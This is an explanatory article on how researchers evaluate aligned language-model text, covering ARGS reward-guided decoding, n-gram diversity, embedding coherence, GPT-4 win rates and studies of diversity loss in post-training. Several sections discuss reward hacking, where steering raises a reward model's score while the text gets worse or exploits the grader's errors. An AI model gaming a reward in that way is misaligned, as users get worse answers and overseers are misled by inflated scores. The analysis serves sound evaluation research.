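# Measuring the coherence, diversity and quality of aligned text, and the limits of win rates from GPT-4 judges

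## What do researchers measure when they test aligned text?

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. By default, it imitates the text it learned from, a good deal of which is unhelpful, false or harmful. Alignment methods train the model, or steer it while it writes, to bring its answers closer to what people want. The resulting text is called aligned text.

Anyone who proposes a new alignment method has to show that the text got better. Researchers who work on steering have settled on four figures for this:

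- **Average reward** is the mean score that a model of human preferences gives to the answers.
- **Diversity** is a measure of how little an answer repeats itself.
- **Coherence** is meant to show whether an answer fits its prompt.
- **The win–tie rate** is the share of comparisons in which a second language model, acting as judge, rates the new answer at least as good as a baseline's. The baseline is the method or model under comparison.

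*ARGS: Alignment as Reward-Guided Search* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) reported coherence, diversity, quality and GPT-4 win rates, and researchers were still copying its evaluation in 2026.

### How a model picks its words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A separate rule, the decoding method, then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

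Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, so the same prompt always produces the same answer. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, usually after removing unlikely candidates. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together pass a threshold.

The decoding method affects quality even before alignment. Greedy decoding tends to repeat text. In one example from Khanov and colleagues, a user wants to put on a Christmas light show, and the greedy answer contains the same question three times, about how many strings of lights the user wants to connect. Sampling avoids this repetition, but the text may drift away from the prompt.

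### Reward models, and two ways of using them

To build a reward model, researchers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a single score, r. Training adjusts the model to make σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) as high as possible, where σ converts the gap between the scores into a predicted probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, a person is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either answer. If they differ by one point, the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer is about 73%.

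That formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score would leave the reward model just as good, so the scale has no natural zero.

Alignment by training uses human preferences to change the language model. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to raise the scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the parameters directly from human comparisons, without a reward model. Decoding-time alignment leaves the parameters unchanged and uses the reward to help choose each token. A developer who wants different preferences can swap in another reward model without retraining anything, but every answer takes extra computation.

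Alignment balances the reward against the original model's probabilities. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual target, in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. A larger β keeps the aligned model closer to the original. In the paper's example, a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, and the user's rewards for them are 1 and 2, respectively. With β at 1, alignment only moves the split to 77% and 23%, so the user still usually gets the answer they like less. Giving the reward more weight would make the preferred answer more likely, but it would also promote any answer that the reward model overrates.

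### The ARGS method and its scores

ARGS scores each candidate token v with one line:

s(v) = LM(v | x) + w · r(x, v)

Here x is the prompt plus the text so far, LM is the language model's score for the token v, r is the reward for the text with v added, and w sets the strength of the steering, with zero giving ordinary decoding. At each step the method takes the k most probable tokens, appends each to the text, and has the reward model score the k results. ARGS-greedy then picks the token with the highest combined score, while ARGS-stochastic picks one of the k at random, favouring high scores.

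The reward model was trained on complete answers, but here it has to score fragments. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting signal as noisy in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*.

Khanov and colleagues ran their main test on LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, using HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless"), an Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers chose the better of two answers. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, then trained a reward model from the fine-tuned version, which scored the preferred answer higher in 74.58% of validation pairs. They set w to 1.5 and k to 10, the values with the best average reward in validation, and capped answers at 128 tokens, about a paragraph.

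The table gives their scores with and without the fine-tuning. Contrastive search, one of the baselines, is a decoding method that penalizes tokens too similar to the text before them.

| Decoding method | Reward, original model | Reward, fine-tuned | Diversity, original model | Diversity, fine-tuned | Coherence, original model | Coherence, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 3.981 | 5.732 | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.426 | 0.544 |
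| Top-k | 3.757 | 5.476 | 0.679 | 0.783 | 0.463 | 0.551 |
| Nucleus | 3.313 | 5.117 | 0.743 | 0.813 | 0.455 | 0.542 |
| Contrastive | 3.823 | 5.245 | 0.668 | 0.824 | 0.352 | 0.470 |
| ARGS-greedy | 5.026 | 6.872 | 0.611 | 0.670 | 0.456 | 0.526 |
| ARGS-stochastic | 4.787 | 6.558 | 0.700 | 0.772 | 0.463 | 0.525 |

ARGS-greedy clearly gets the highest reward with both versions of the model. On the fine-tuned model, though, its coherence is slightly lower than plain greedy decoding's (0.526 against 0.544), and its diversity is higher than greedy decoding's but lower than that of top-k, nucleus and contrastive search. Fine-tuning raised greedy decoding's reward by 1.75 points, more than the further 1.14 that steering with ARGS-greedy added.

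The paper's headline result is a 19.56% improvement in average reward (its table gives 19.9%). Neither percentage means much, because the reward scale has no natural zero. Adding ten points to every score would shrink the same improvement to 7%. The 1.14-point gap between the averages is more useful because it wouldn't change. Under the reward model, a gap of that size between two answers corresponds to a 76% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one.

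Khanov and colleagues also compared ARGS with alignment by training. They used a smaller model, OPT-1.3b, and prompts from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset of Reddit-style questions.

| Method | Alignment happens in | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | decoding | 5.98 | 0.322 | 0.390 |
| PPO | training | 5.88 | 0.247 | 0.264 |
| DPO | training | 5.65 | 0.096 | 0.372 |

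ARGS and PPO are nearly level on reward, and ARGS leads on the other two measures. The PPO run used a software package's default settings, so these results are a narrow basis for ranking the methods. The diversity scores are also low. Even ARGS has about half the diversity of greedy decoding on the fine-tuned LLaMA, and DPO's score of 0.096 suggests its answers are full of repeated phrases, which the reward scores don't show.

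### Why reward is not enough

Khanov and colleagues include an answer about winter gloves among their examples in favour of ARGS. The greedy answer is a useless question about what "winter glove" means. The ARGS answer recommends leather gloves, but it has seven consecutive sentences that begin "They are also" and calls the gloves durable three times. It is the better answer, but most readers would still find it badly written. A reward model that scores text token by token can keep rewarding further praise of the gloves.

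Text can also fail by being varied but irrelevant. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models...*, ran ARGS as a baseline on several newer models. With Gemma3-4B, HH-RLHF prompts and the Eurus reward model, ARGS had the highest diversity in the comparison, 0.933, but a coherence of only 0.025, while other methods on the same model scored about 0.65 for coherence. Its answers hardly repeated themselves but had almost nothing to do with the prompts.

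Average reward was also very low in that run, so it reflected the failure. In other cases it can be misleading. Wang and colleagues ran ARGS on Qwen3-8B at four steering strengths and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of the unsteered model. They saw no problem at the lowest strength. As they increased the strength, average reward kept rising, but the win–tie rate, which counts ties in favour of ARGS, fell below 40%. GPT-4 therefore preferred the unsteered answer more than 60% of the time.

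The paper uses "reward hacking" for cases where the score goes up but the text gets worse, and "over-steering" for cases where the steering is so strong that the reward itself drops. With a cap on the reward that any single token could earn, average reward fell and the win–tie rate recovered.

### Grading with the model that did the steering

Reward hacking is hard to spot from average reward when the same reward model steers and scores the text, as Khanov and colleagues state it does in their evaluation of ARGS. ARGS picks tokens because they raise the reward, so a high average reward shows that the steering works. It is much weaker evidence of quality, since this reward model ranks about one pair in four differently from people, and any error that the steering exploits raises the score. The comparison with DPO is flawed for the same reason, because ARGS and PPO both optimised against the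 reward model used to score them, while DPO never used it.

Experiments by Kanai and colleagues suggest how large the effect can be, although they weren't designed to measure it. Their method, AISP, adds random noise to the model's internal state and shifts the noise toward values that lead to high rewards. They compared it with best-of-N, which in this case generated 1,024 answers and kept the one with the highest reward. The reward model guiding the search was UltraRM in some runs and Eurus in others, but UltraRM graded the final answers in all of them.

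For Llama3-8B on SHP prompts, AISP scored −1.39 when UltraRM guided the search and −6.17 when Eurus did. Best-of-N scored −2.38 and −6.42, respectively. Eurus may be a worse guide, which would explain some of the drop. But AISP's lead over best-of-N also shrank, from 0.99 points to 0.25, and it shrank in all six combinations of language model and dataset tested. Part of AISP's advantage therefore seems to come from fitting one particular grader better.

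The obvious remedy is to grade with a different reward model, as Hu and colleagues did. ARGS lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score from 1.81 to −9.57 on 100 general instructions, but raised it from −6.47 to −3.51 on 100 harmful requests. ARGS was a baseline in that paper, so it may not have been tuned as carefully as possible. The grader was also only partly independent, because it came from the same Skywork family as the reward models used for steering.

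Reward models can disagree about which answer is better. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3 write ten answers to each of 300 prompts and ranked them with several reward models. UltraRM and one of the Skywork models disagreed on 40.3% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. They agreed on the best of the ten answers only 19.7% of the time. When two reward models differ this much, a method that scores well under one and badly under the other has not clearly failed.

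Researchers add a model judge partly to detect reward hacking. GPT-4 took no part in the steering, so the method could not exploit its particular mistakes. Wang and colleagues list monitoring reward hacking as one purpose of their GPT-4 evaluation. Khanov and colleagues describe the purpose more loosely, as catching aspects of language quality that the other scores miss.

### The same figures in later papers

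*Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) switches between several aligned models from one token to the next. It evaluates the resulting text with average reward, diversity, coherence and a GPT-4 win–tie rate on 300 prompts, the same number as ARGS. It also cites ARGS for its length limits but reverses them, giving 128 tokens for the prompt and 2,048 for the answer, probably a copying error. Its headline gain in reward, "up to 1.56x", is a ratio, so like a percentage it depends on where the scale's zero lies.

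Wang and colleagues, writing for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, again follow ARGS on all four measures and on the 300 prompts.

Papers sometimes use the same metric names for different measurements. *DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports reward, diversity, coherence and a score from a model judge. Its coherence score compares the answer with a reference answer that people preferred, whereas ARGS compares the answer with the prompt, so a coherence of 0.43 in the *DNAlign* table and one of 0.53 in the ARGS table are not on the same scale. Its judge, a version of DeepSeek-R1, marks each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it with a baseline. The reward measure is still circular, because UltraRM supplies the rewards that train the steering function and also grades the output.

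Diversity and coherence scores also differ less between methods with newer language models. Wang and colleagues report results for nine methods, including the unsteered model, using Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF prompts. Average reward ranges from 2.76 to 3.33, but diversity stays between 0.78 and 0.80 and coherence between 0.61 and 0.62. All nine use greedy selection, which narrows the range somewhat. Wang and colleagues take the similar scores as a sign that their method raises reward without harming the text, but this is a fair reading only if the two formulas would have detected the harm.

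## How is diversity measured, within one answer and between answers?

The diversity score in ARGS measures how little an answer repeats its own phrases, so a model can score well and still give every user the same answer. Detecting this requires comparing several answers to the same prompt, and researchers who have done so report large losses of diversity after alignment.

### Repetition within an answer

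An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Khanov and colleagues count the runs of two, three and four tokens in an answer. At each length they divide the number of different runs by the total number, and then they multiply the three fractions:

diversity = (unique 2-grams / total 2-grams) × (unique 3-grams / total 3-grams) × (unique 4-grams / total 4-grams)

Counting words instead of tokens, "the cat sat on the mat" scores 1.0 because no pair of words occurs twice. Writing the sentence twice in a row gives 11 pairs, but only 6 different ones, which are the original five plus "mat the" where the copies meet. The 10 three-word runs and the 9 four-word runs also include 6 different ones each, so the score is 6/11 × 6/10 × 6/9 = 0.218. A third copy would lower it to 0.053.

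Because the formula multiplies three fractions, even moderate repetition gives a score that looks low. For example, three fractions of about 0.875 would give ARGS-greedy's average of 0.670 on the fine-tuned model.

The table applies the formula, again counting words, to the Christmas-light and winter-glove examples from the ARGS paper.

| Prompt | Answer | Words | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas lights | Greedy: asks about strings of lights three times | 99 | 0.33 |
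| Christmas lights | ARGS: suggests equipment and a test run | 90 | 0.92 |
| Winter gloves | Greedy: asks what "winter glove" means | 19 | 1.00 |
| Winter gloves | ARGS: recommends leather, but repeats itself | 95 | 0.54 |

For the lights, the score correctly places the answer that gets stuck on one question far below the one with a plan. For the gloves, it correctly penalises the steered answer, in which only 65 of the 94 word pairs are different, but it ranks that answer below the useless greedy one.

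Much of the greedy glove answer's advantage comes from being short. Its 19 words leave little room for repetition, whereas any long text reuses common phrases. The first two sentences of the ARGS answer about lights, 52 words in all, score 1.0. The third adds new and sensible advice but reuses "I think", "would be to" and "power strips", and the score for the whole answer falls to 0.92. A method that produces longer answers will therefore tend to look more repetitive. The ARGS tests cap answer length, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because some answers stop far short of the cap.

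A diversity score can also be too high. Words drawn at random from a dictionary would score close to 1, because the same pair would rarely come up twice, whereas good writing repeats names, technical terms and ordinary connecting phrases. On the fine-tuned LLaMA model, contrastive search had the highest diversity but the lowest coherence, and the irrelevant ARGS answers from Gemma3-4B scored even higher for diversity. A more useful target would be the score of answers that people wrote to the same prompts at a similar length. The ARGS tables don't include that score, so it's hard to say whether a rise from 0.619 to 0.670 brings the text closer to good writing or only means it has fewer repetitive loops.

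### The same good paragraph for everyone

Suppose a model answers every request for a bedtime story with the same well-written paragraph, in which no pair of consecutive words occurs twice. Each copy scores 1.0, so the model's average is also 1.0. The formula scores each answer separately, so repetition between answers doesn't lower the score.

The ARGS paper's abstract credits the method with "semantic diversity", meaning variety of meaning, but the formula only counts strings of tokens within an answer. The results therefore support only the narrower claim, made later in the paper, that the answers are lexically diverse. ARGS-greedy, like any greedy method, always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so its between-answer diversity is zero, whatever its score in the table. ARGS-stochastic can give different answers to the same prompt, but its higher score also reflects only variety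 within each answer. Khanov and colleagues report no measure of how much the answers differ from one another.

Diversity between answers matters most when people want options, as in brainstorming or fiction, and when many users ask about questions on which reasonable people disagree. It also matters for accuracy, because a common way to improve a model's answers to maths problems is to generate several answers to each problem and take the most frequent one, which doesn't help if they're all the same.

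### Comparing several answers to one prompt

Researchers measure between-answer diversity by sampling answers to each prompt, often 10 to 50, scoring each set and averaging the scores over prompts. The scores vary in which differences between answers they measure.

The simplest ones compare wording. A researcher can pool all the answers and count distinct n-grams, but must then correct for length, since the share of new phrases falls as a text grows. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use a correction that divides the number of distinct n-grams, U, by the number one would expect from random draws:

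U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

Here T is the total number of n-grams and V is the model's vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a thousand random draws would give about 990 different items, while 100,000 draws would give only about 43,000. Dividing by this expected number instead of by T therefore lowers the scores of long sets of answers less.

Self-BLEU also compares wording. BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many n-grams a text shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each answer with the other answers as references and averages the results, so a high value means low diversity. Both measures can count paraphrases as diversity. For example, "Buses are cheapest" and "The least expensive option is the bus" give the same advice but share no two-word sequence.

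Embedding distance is meant to compare meanings instead. A sentence embedding represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. Answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually a format, so their embeddings tend to be similar even if their ideas differ.

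Embeddings can also be similar when two answers disagree, as with "take the bus" and "don't take the bus". Entailment-based diversity uses a classifier that estimates the probability that one sentence follows from another and the probability that it contradicts it. The similarity of two answers is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both directions, and diversity is 1 minus the average similarity. Diversity is near 0 when every answer implies the others, about 1 when the answers are unrelated, and above 1 when they contradict one another. The classifiers are trained on single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues compare each sentence of one answer with the sentence in the same position in the other. Two answers that make the same points in a different order could therefore look more diverse than they are.

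The Vendi score estimates how many different answers a set effectively contains. It equals exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of cosine similarities between all K answers, with every entry divided by K. The eigenvalues show how the variation spreads over independent directions. The score is 1 for sixteen identical answers and 16 for sixteen unrelated ones.

A count of distinct meanings is easier to explain to an outsider. NoveltyBench, a 2025 benchmark that Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) describe in *I've Seen How This Goes*, uses a trained classifier to group answers that are equivalent for practical purposes, then counts the groups. The count is only as reliable as the classifier, which is 79% accurate.

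### The same average distance with two ideas or four

Suppose a traveller asks four times for a city to visit. One model recommends Paris twice and Queenstown twice, using the same words each time it repeats a city. Another recommends Paris, Rome, Madrid and Vienna. Assume the Paris and Queenstown answers have a cosine similarity of 0, and any two of the second model's answers have a similarity of 1/3.

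| Four recommendations | Embedding distance | Vendi score | Distinct cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, Paris, Queenstown, Queenstown | 0.67 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Paris, Rome, Madrid, Vienna | 0.67 | 3.5 | 4 |

Both sets have an average distance of 2/3. In the Paris and Queenstown set, two of the six pairs have a distance of 0 and four have a distance of 1. In the European set, all six pairs have a distance of 2/3. The Vendi score differs between the sets because the eigenvalues are 1/2 and 1/2 for the Paris and Queenstown set, and 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6 for the European set.

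Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, observed this weakness in practice when they trained a model to recommend a city and then sampled 100 recommendations. Training on reward alone made the model name the same city repeatedly. When they added average embedding distance to the training target, two cities dominated. The widest spread came from a target based on the determinant of the similarity table, which corresponds to the volume that the embeddings span. However, the determinant is zero whenever any two answers are identical, whether the set has one duplicate or nothing but duplicates. Chen and colleagues avoid this during training by adding 1 to each entry on the table's diagonal.

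For fiction, even a good embedding may compress too much into one number. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) notes that generated stories can differ in surface detail while following the same narrative, and instead compares genre, style, tone and the names of characters and places. Whether two answers count as different depends on the task, so no single formula works for every task.

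Nonsense can also score well on between-answer measures, because random answers differ greatly from one another. Khoriaty and colleagues propose a score to address this. They have a language model read the answers one after another and measure how hard the last one still is to predict, which becomes easier if the answers repeat an idea. They then multiply the result by a measure of how plausible each answer is by itself, which should push nonsense toward zero. On artificial test sets, with the small model Qwen2.5-3B as the reader, pure noise scored 0.05 and a coherent set with three kinds of answer scored 0.19. But a scrambled version with several kinds of answer scored 0.29, so the score only partly filters out nonsense.

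### Why alignment might narrow a model's answers

The exp(r/β) formula for aligned text gives a reason to expect less between-answer diversity. Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often, and their rewards differ by just 0.1 points. Under the reward model, about 52.5% of people would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The aligned model gives that answer 88% of the time with β at 0.05, and more than 99% of the time with β at 0.02. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) warn in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that a slight majority among the people who supply the preferences can become a strong preference in the model.

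How far this happens in practice depends on the strength of the training and on the data. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) was an early test whose design became a template for later work. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, aligns a model by training it with a reward model, as in PPO. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and found that RLHF reduced diversity among answers to the same prompt. It also reduced diversity across prompts, making answers to different questions more alike.

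Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed it in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, which tests how well preference training on one kind of text carries over to another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and then news articles, again with 500 prompts and 16 summaries per prompt. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the embedding distance between summaries was 0.46. It fell to 0.24 with DPO and 0.32 with ORPO, a related preference-training method.

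Diversity fell much more when a larger "teacher" model wrote the example summaries, which the training data marked as better than the original human ones. Embedding distance fell to 0.07 or 0.08 for the methods that learn from a fixed set of examples, compared with 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO, which learn from the model's own attempts. The trained models also picked up a template from the teacher that opens with "The article discusses". About 10% of their summaries followed it, compared with 10.5% of the teacher's and 0.2% of the human ones. A model judge still gave the trained models a higher win rate against human summaries than it gave models trained without the teacher.

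Low diversity is less worrying in summarization than in fiction. Sixteen summaries of the same article should contain the same facts, and a reader normally needs only one. The template is a clearer sign of harm because it appeared in summaries of articles on topics as unrelated as food, Greek islands and football.

### Which stage of training removes diversity

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos and colleagues looked for where in post-training models lose diversity. They used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after every stage of training. The developers turned the same seven-billion-parameter base model into a "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and an "Instruct" version, which answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues drew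 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from maths to story writing, and removed the written reasoning before scoring.

The table shows how much embedding distance each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Remaining | 38 | 34 |

Both versions keep little more than a third of the original diversity, but they lose the rest at different points. Think lost most of its diversity before preference training. Its fine-tuning data came from only two teacher models, while Instruct's came from a broader mix. Instruct also started from Think's fine-tuned copy, so its first figure combines Think's large loss with a partial recovery.

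That makes it hard to separate the effect of the data from the effect of training in that order. Still, the result fits the summaries study, where the steepest loss also followed training on a teacher's text, and it is evidence against blaming preference training alone. Someone comparing only a base model with a finished chatbot would have attributed the whole drop to "alignment", though for Think nearly all of it came from imitation.

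Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's answers were less diverse because it reasons before answering. Turning the reasoning off sharply reduced accuracy on hard tasks but didn't restore diversity. The loss of diversity seems to come from what the model has learned, not from the format of its output.

The results in this study depend heavily on the choice of measure. On average, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effectively different answers to about 1.8, while length-adjusted distinct n-grams stayed stable or rose. On story prompts, Think's score for distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher using only distinct n-grams would have reported that training more than tripled the diversity of the stories. The fall in embedding distance suggests that the model had learned to tell similar stories in more varied words.

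On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, Think's embedding distance fell by 78%, but its entailment score stayed above 1, which means its answers still contradicted one another. Instruct's entailment score dropped below 1. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the contradictions in Think's answers reflect a real range of views or inconsistency.

Khoriaty and colleagues found a similar decline in an earlier model, OLMo-2-7B, using their surprise-based score. They drew 10 answers to each of 300 prompts, and diversity fell at every stage, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and DPO to reinforcement learning. Because their score uses no embeddings, the decline is unlikely to be an artifact of embedding models.

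### Do different models give the same answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether asking several models gives more varied answers than asking one repeatedly. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, picked 100, and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced the same sentence word for word when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

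For comparison, answers to unrelated requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Part of the gap between those figures and 0.8 comes from topic, since two answers about iPhone cases will naturally resemble each other more than an answer about iPhone cases resembles one about grief. For a fairer comparison, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Of those pairs, 20% to 32% were also above 0.8, and the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in a similar style.

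Some of the effect remains, since the pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. But neither study includes human answers to the same requests. People asked for a motto about wealth might also produce a lot of clichés, and without their answers no one can say how much more uniform the models are than people. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* also describes its comparison with unrelated answers as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

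The two groups also disagree about the study's best-known example, in which the models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each of 750 answers compared time to. Some answers offered several metaphors; a river appeared in 80.5% of them all, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. In Jiang and colleagues' data, a river appeared in 90.2% of answers and a weaver in only 3.3%.

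The responses therefore have one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones, rather than two clusters, which still shows little diversity. The stronger criticism is that time is an unrepresentative topic. Schaeffer and colleagues tried eleven others, such as love, silence and travel, and found that time was among the least diverse, so it shows how uniform models can be but probably overstates how uniform they usually are.

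*Artificial Hivemind* is weaker evidence about alignment than the Olmo study, because its main results compare finished models with each other rather than with their own earlier versions. Shared training data could make models alike even without alignment.

### Can users still get the other answers?

All of these measurements use a plain prompt and record a model's default answers. A model with a narrow range of default answers might still give others if prompted for them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changes to the prompt reliably raised measured diversity, which suggests that the models they tested could still produce the rarer ideas.

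Dierking and colleagues found a limit to this. They fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to put the individual or the group first, and always rewarded the same side. They did this for each side of six cultural-value dimensions. When the prompt took no position, the models soon chose the trained side on almost every new question. With further training, they also became worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the other side.

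In most of the failures, the models could no longer identify which answer matched the view described in the prompt. They mostly weren't refusing to answer. Further training on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability and left the models' default answers mostly unchanged. The training here was deliberately one-sided, while developers of real chatbots train for many goals, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over directly. The result still shows that a narrow default and an inability to answer otherwise are different problems, and the usual diversity scores can't be used to distinguish them.

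### Diversity among good answers

A base model's variety includes a lot of bad answers. If alignment removes mistakes, diversity falls but users lose nothing. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore measure diversity only among answers that are good enough, and models with preference training score higher on that measure.

This finding can be consistent with the others, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose a base model gives 16 different answers, of which 3 are good, and an aligned model gives 16 good answers that express 4 ideas, four times each. Across all answers, the base model has 16 ideas and the aligned model has 4. Among good answers, the aligned model has more ideas, 4 to 3. But if a researcher averages the distance between good answers, scoring 0 for the same idea and 1 for a different one, the base model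 scores higher, 1.0 to 0.8. Either model can therefore appear more diverse, depending on whether the researcher counts the good ideas or averages the distance between good answers.

The Olmo study allows a partial test with real answers. On six tasks where a program can check correctness, Karouzos and colleagues compared how much embedding distance fell among all answers with how much it fell among correct ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained once they dropped the incorrect answers, so nearly all of the lost variety had come from mistakes. On MBPP, another programming set, 38% of the loss remained, and on maths problems 57% to 64% did. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about format, 83% remained.

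These figures average distances, so they could miss an aligned model's advantage in the number of good answers. The Vendi score is closer to a count of different answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, about 8.5 of the base model's 16 answers were correct, and these amounted to 1.7 effectively different answers. The aligned models had nearly twice as many correct answers, about 15, but these amounted to only 1.3 to 1.6 effectively different ones. On this task, the results point in the opposite direction from those of Shypula and colleagues, although the gap is small and school maths problems leave little room for variety.

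Variety among correct answers also has a practical use. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that were each right about 49% of the time on a set of algebra problems. One was the Think model with its reasoning switched off. The other was trained directly from the base model with reinforcement learning on maths, and its correct answers were twice as diverse. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the second model's accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

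Models trained in that way, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO, kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average but missed most of the improvement in accuracy. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

The question matters most for fiction, and is hardest to answer there, because no program can check whether a story is good. On story prompts, the base model's 16 attempts amounted to 6.9 effectively different stories, and the aligned models' attempts to about 2.6. A model judge preferred the aligned stories more than 97% of the time, but comparing stories in pairs doesn't show how many of the base model's stories were worth reading. By a rough calculation that assumes every aligned story is acceptable, the aligned models offer more acceptable variety only if fewer than about 38% of the base model's different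 stories are acceptable.

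## What does the coherence score measure?

The coherence score in the ARGS paper measures how similar an answer's embedding is to its prompt's. Researchers report coherence alongside diversity because a varied answer can have nothing to do with its prompt. The score drops when an answer leaves the subject, but it can miss an answer that stays on the subject and contradicts itself, confuses cause and effect, or asks a question the user has already answered.

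### The angle between prompt and answer

Khanov and colleagues took the formula from *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced contrastive search. It relies on SimCSE, a neural network that turns a sentence into an embedding. SimCSE reads the prompt and the answer separately and produces one list of numbers for each, p and a. The coherence score is the cosine of the angle between them:

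coherence = (p · a) / (‖p‖ × ‖a‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, then adds the results. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the prompt's embedding is (3, 4, 0) and an answer's is (4, 3, 0). The top of the fraction is 3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the score is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16°. An answer on another subject, with the embedding (0, 3, 4), would score 12/25 = 0.48, an angle of about 61°. Doubling every number in the first answer's embedding wouldn't change its score, because the top and bottom of the fraction would both double.

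The published score is the average over all test prompts. On the fine-tuned LLaMA model, ARGS-greedy averages 0.526, which corresponds to an angle of about 58°, and plain greedy decoding averages 0.544, or about 57°. Khanov and colleagues report that steering preserves coherence at strengths of 0.5 and 1 but lowers it when too strong. Their main results use a strength of 1.5.

An answer that copied the prompt word for word would get the highest possible score, 1. A helpful answer has to add something, so beyond some point more similarity is a bad sign, but the formula doesn't specify that point. As with diversity, the ARGS tables don't include a score for human answers that could serve as a target.

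### Answers that stay on topic and still fail

An example in the ARGS paper shows the problem. A user wants advice on job interviews. The assistant has already asked twice what kind of work the user is looking for, and the user has said that call centres, restaurants and warehouses would all be fine. The greedy answer asks again what kind of work the user wants. The ARGS answer suggests practising answers aloud, dressing well and bringing the right documents. Khanov and colleagues don't give coherence scores for single answers, but the greedy one nearly repeats two sentences of the prompt, so a similarity score is unlikely to penalise it.

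The coherence score can also miss errors of logic. "The drought caused the fire" and "the fire caused the drought" contain the same words. Their embeddings may differ a little, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the false statement will be further from a prompt about droughts and fires.

Relevance to the prompt also doesn't separate safe answers from harmful ones. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) shows two answers to a user who asks how to hack into someone's computer. One recommends software that records keystrokes, and the other advises against hacking. Both are about hacking into a personal computer, so both are relevant to the prompt.

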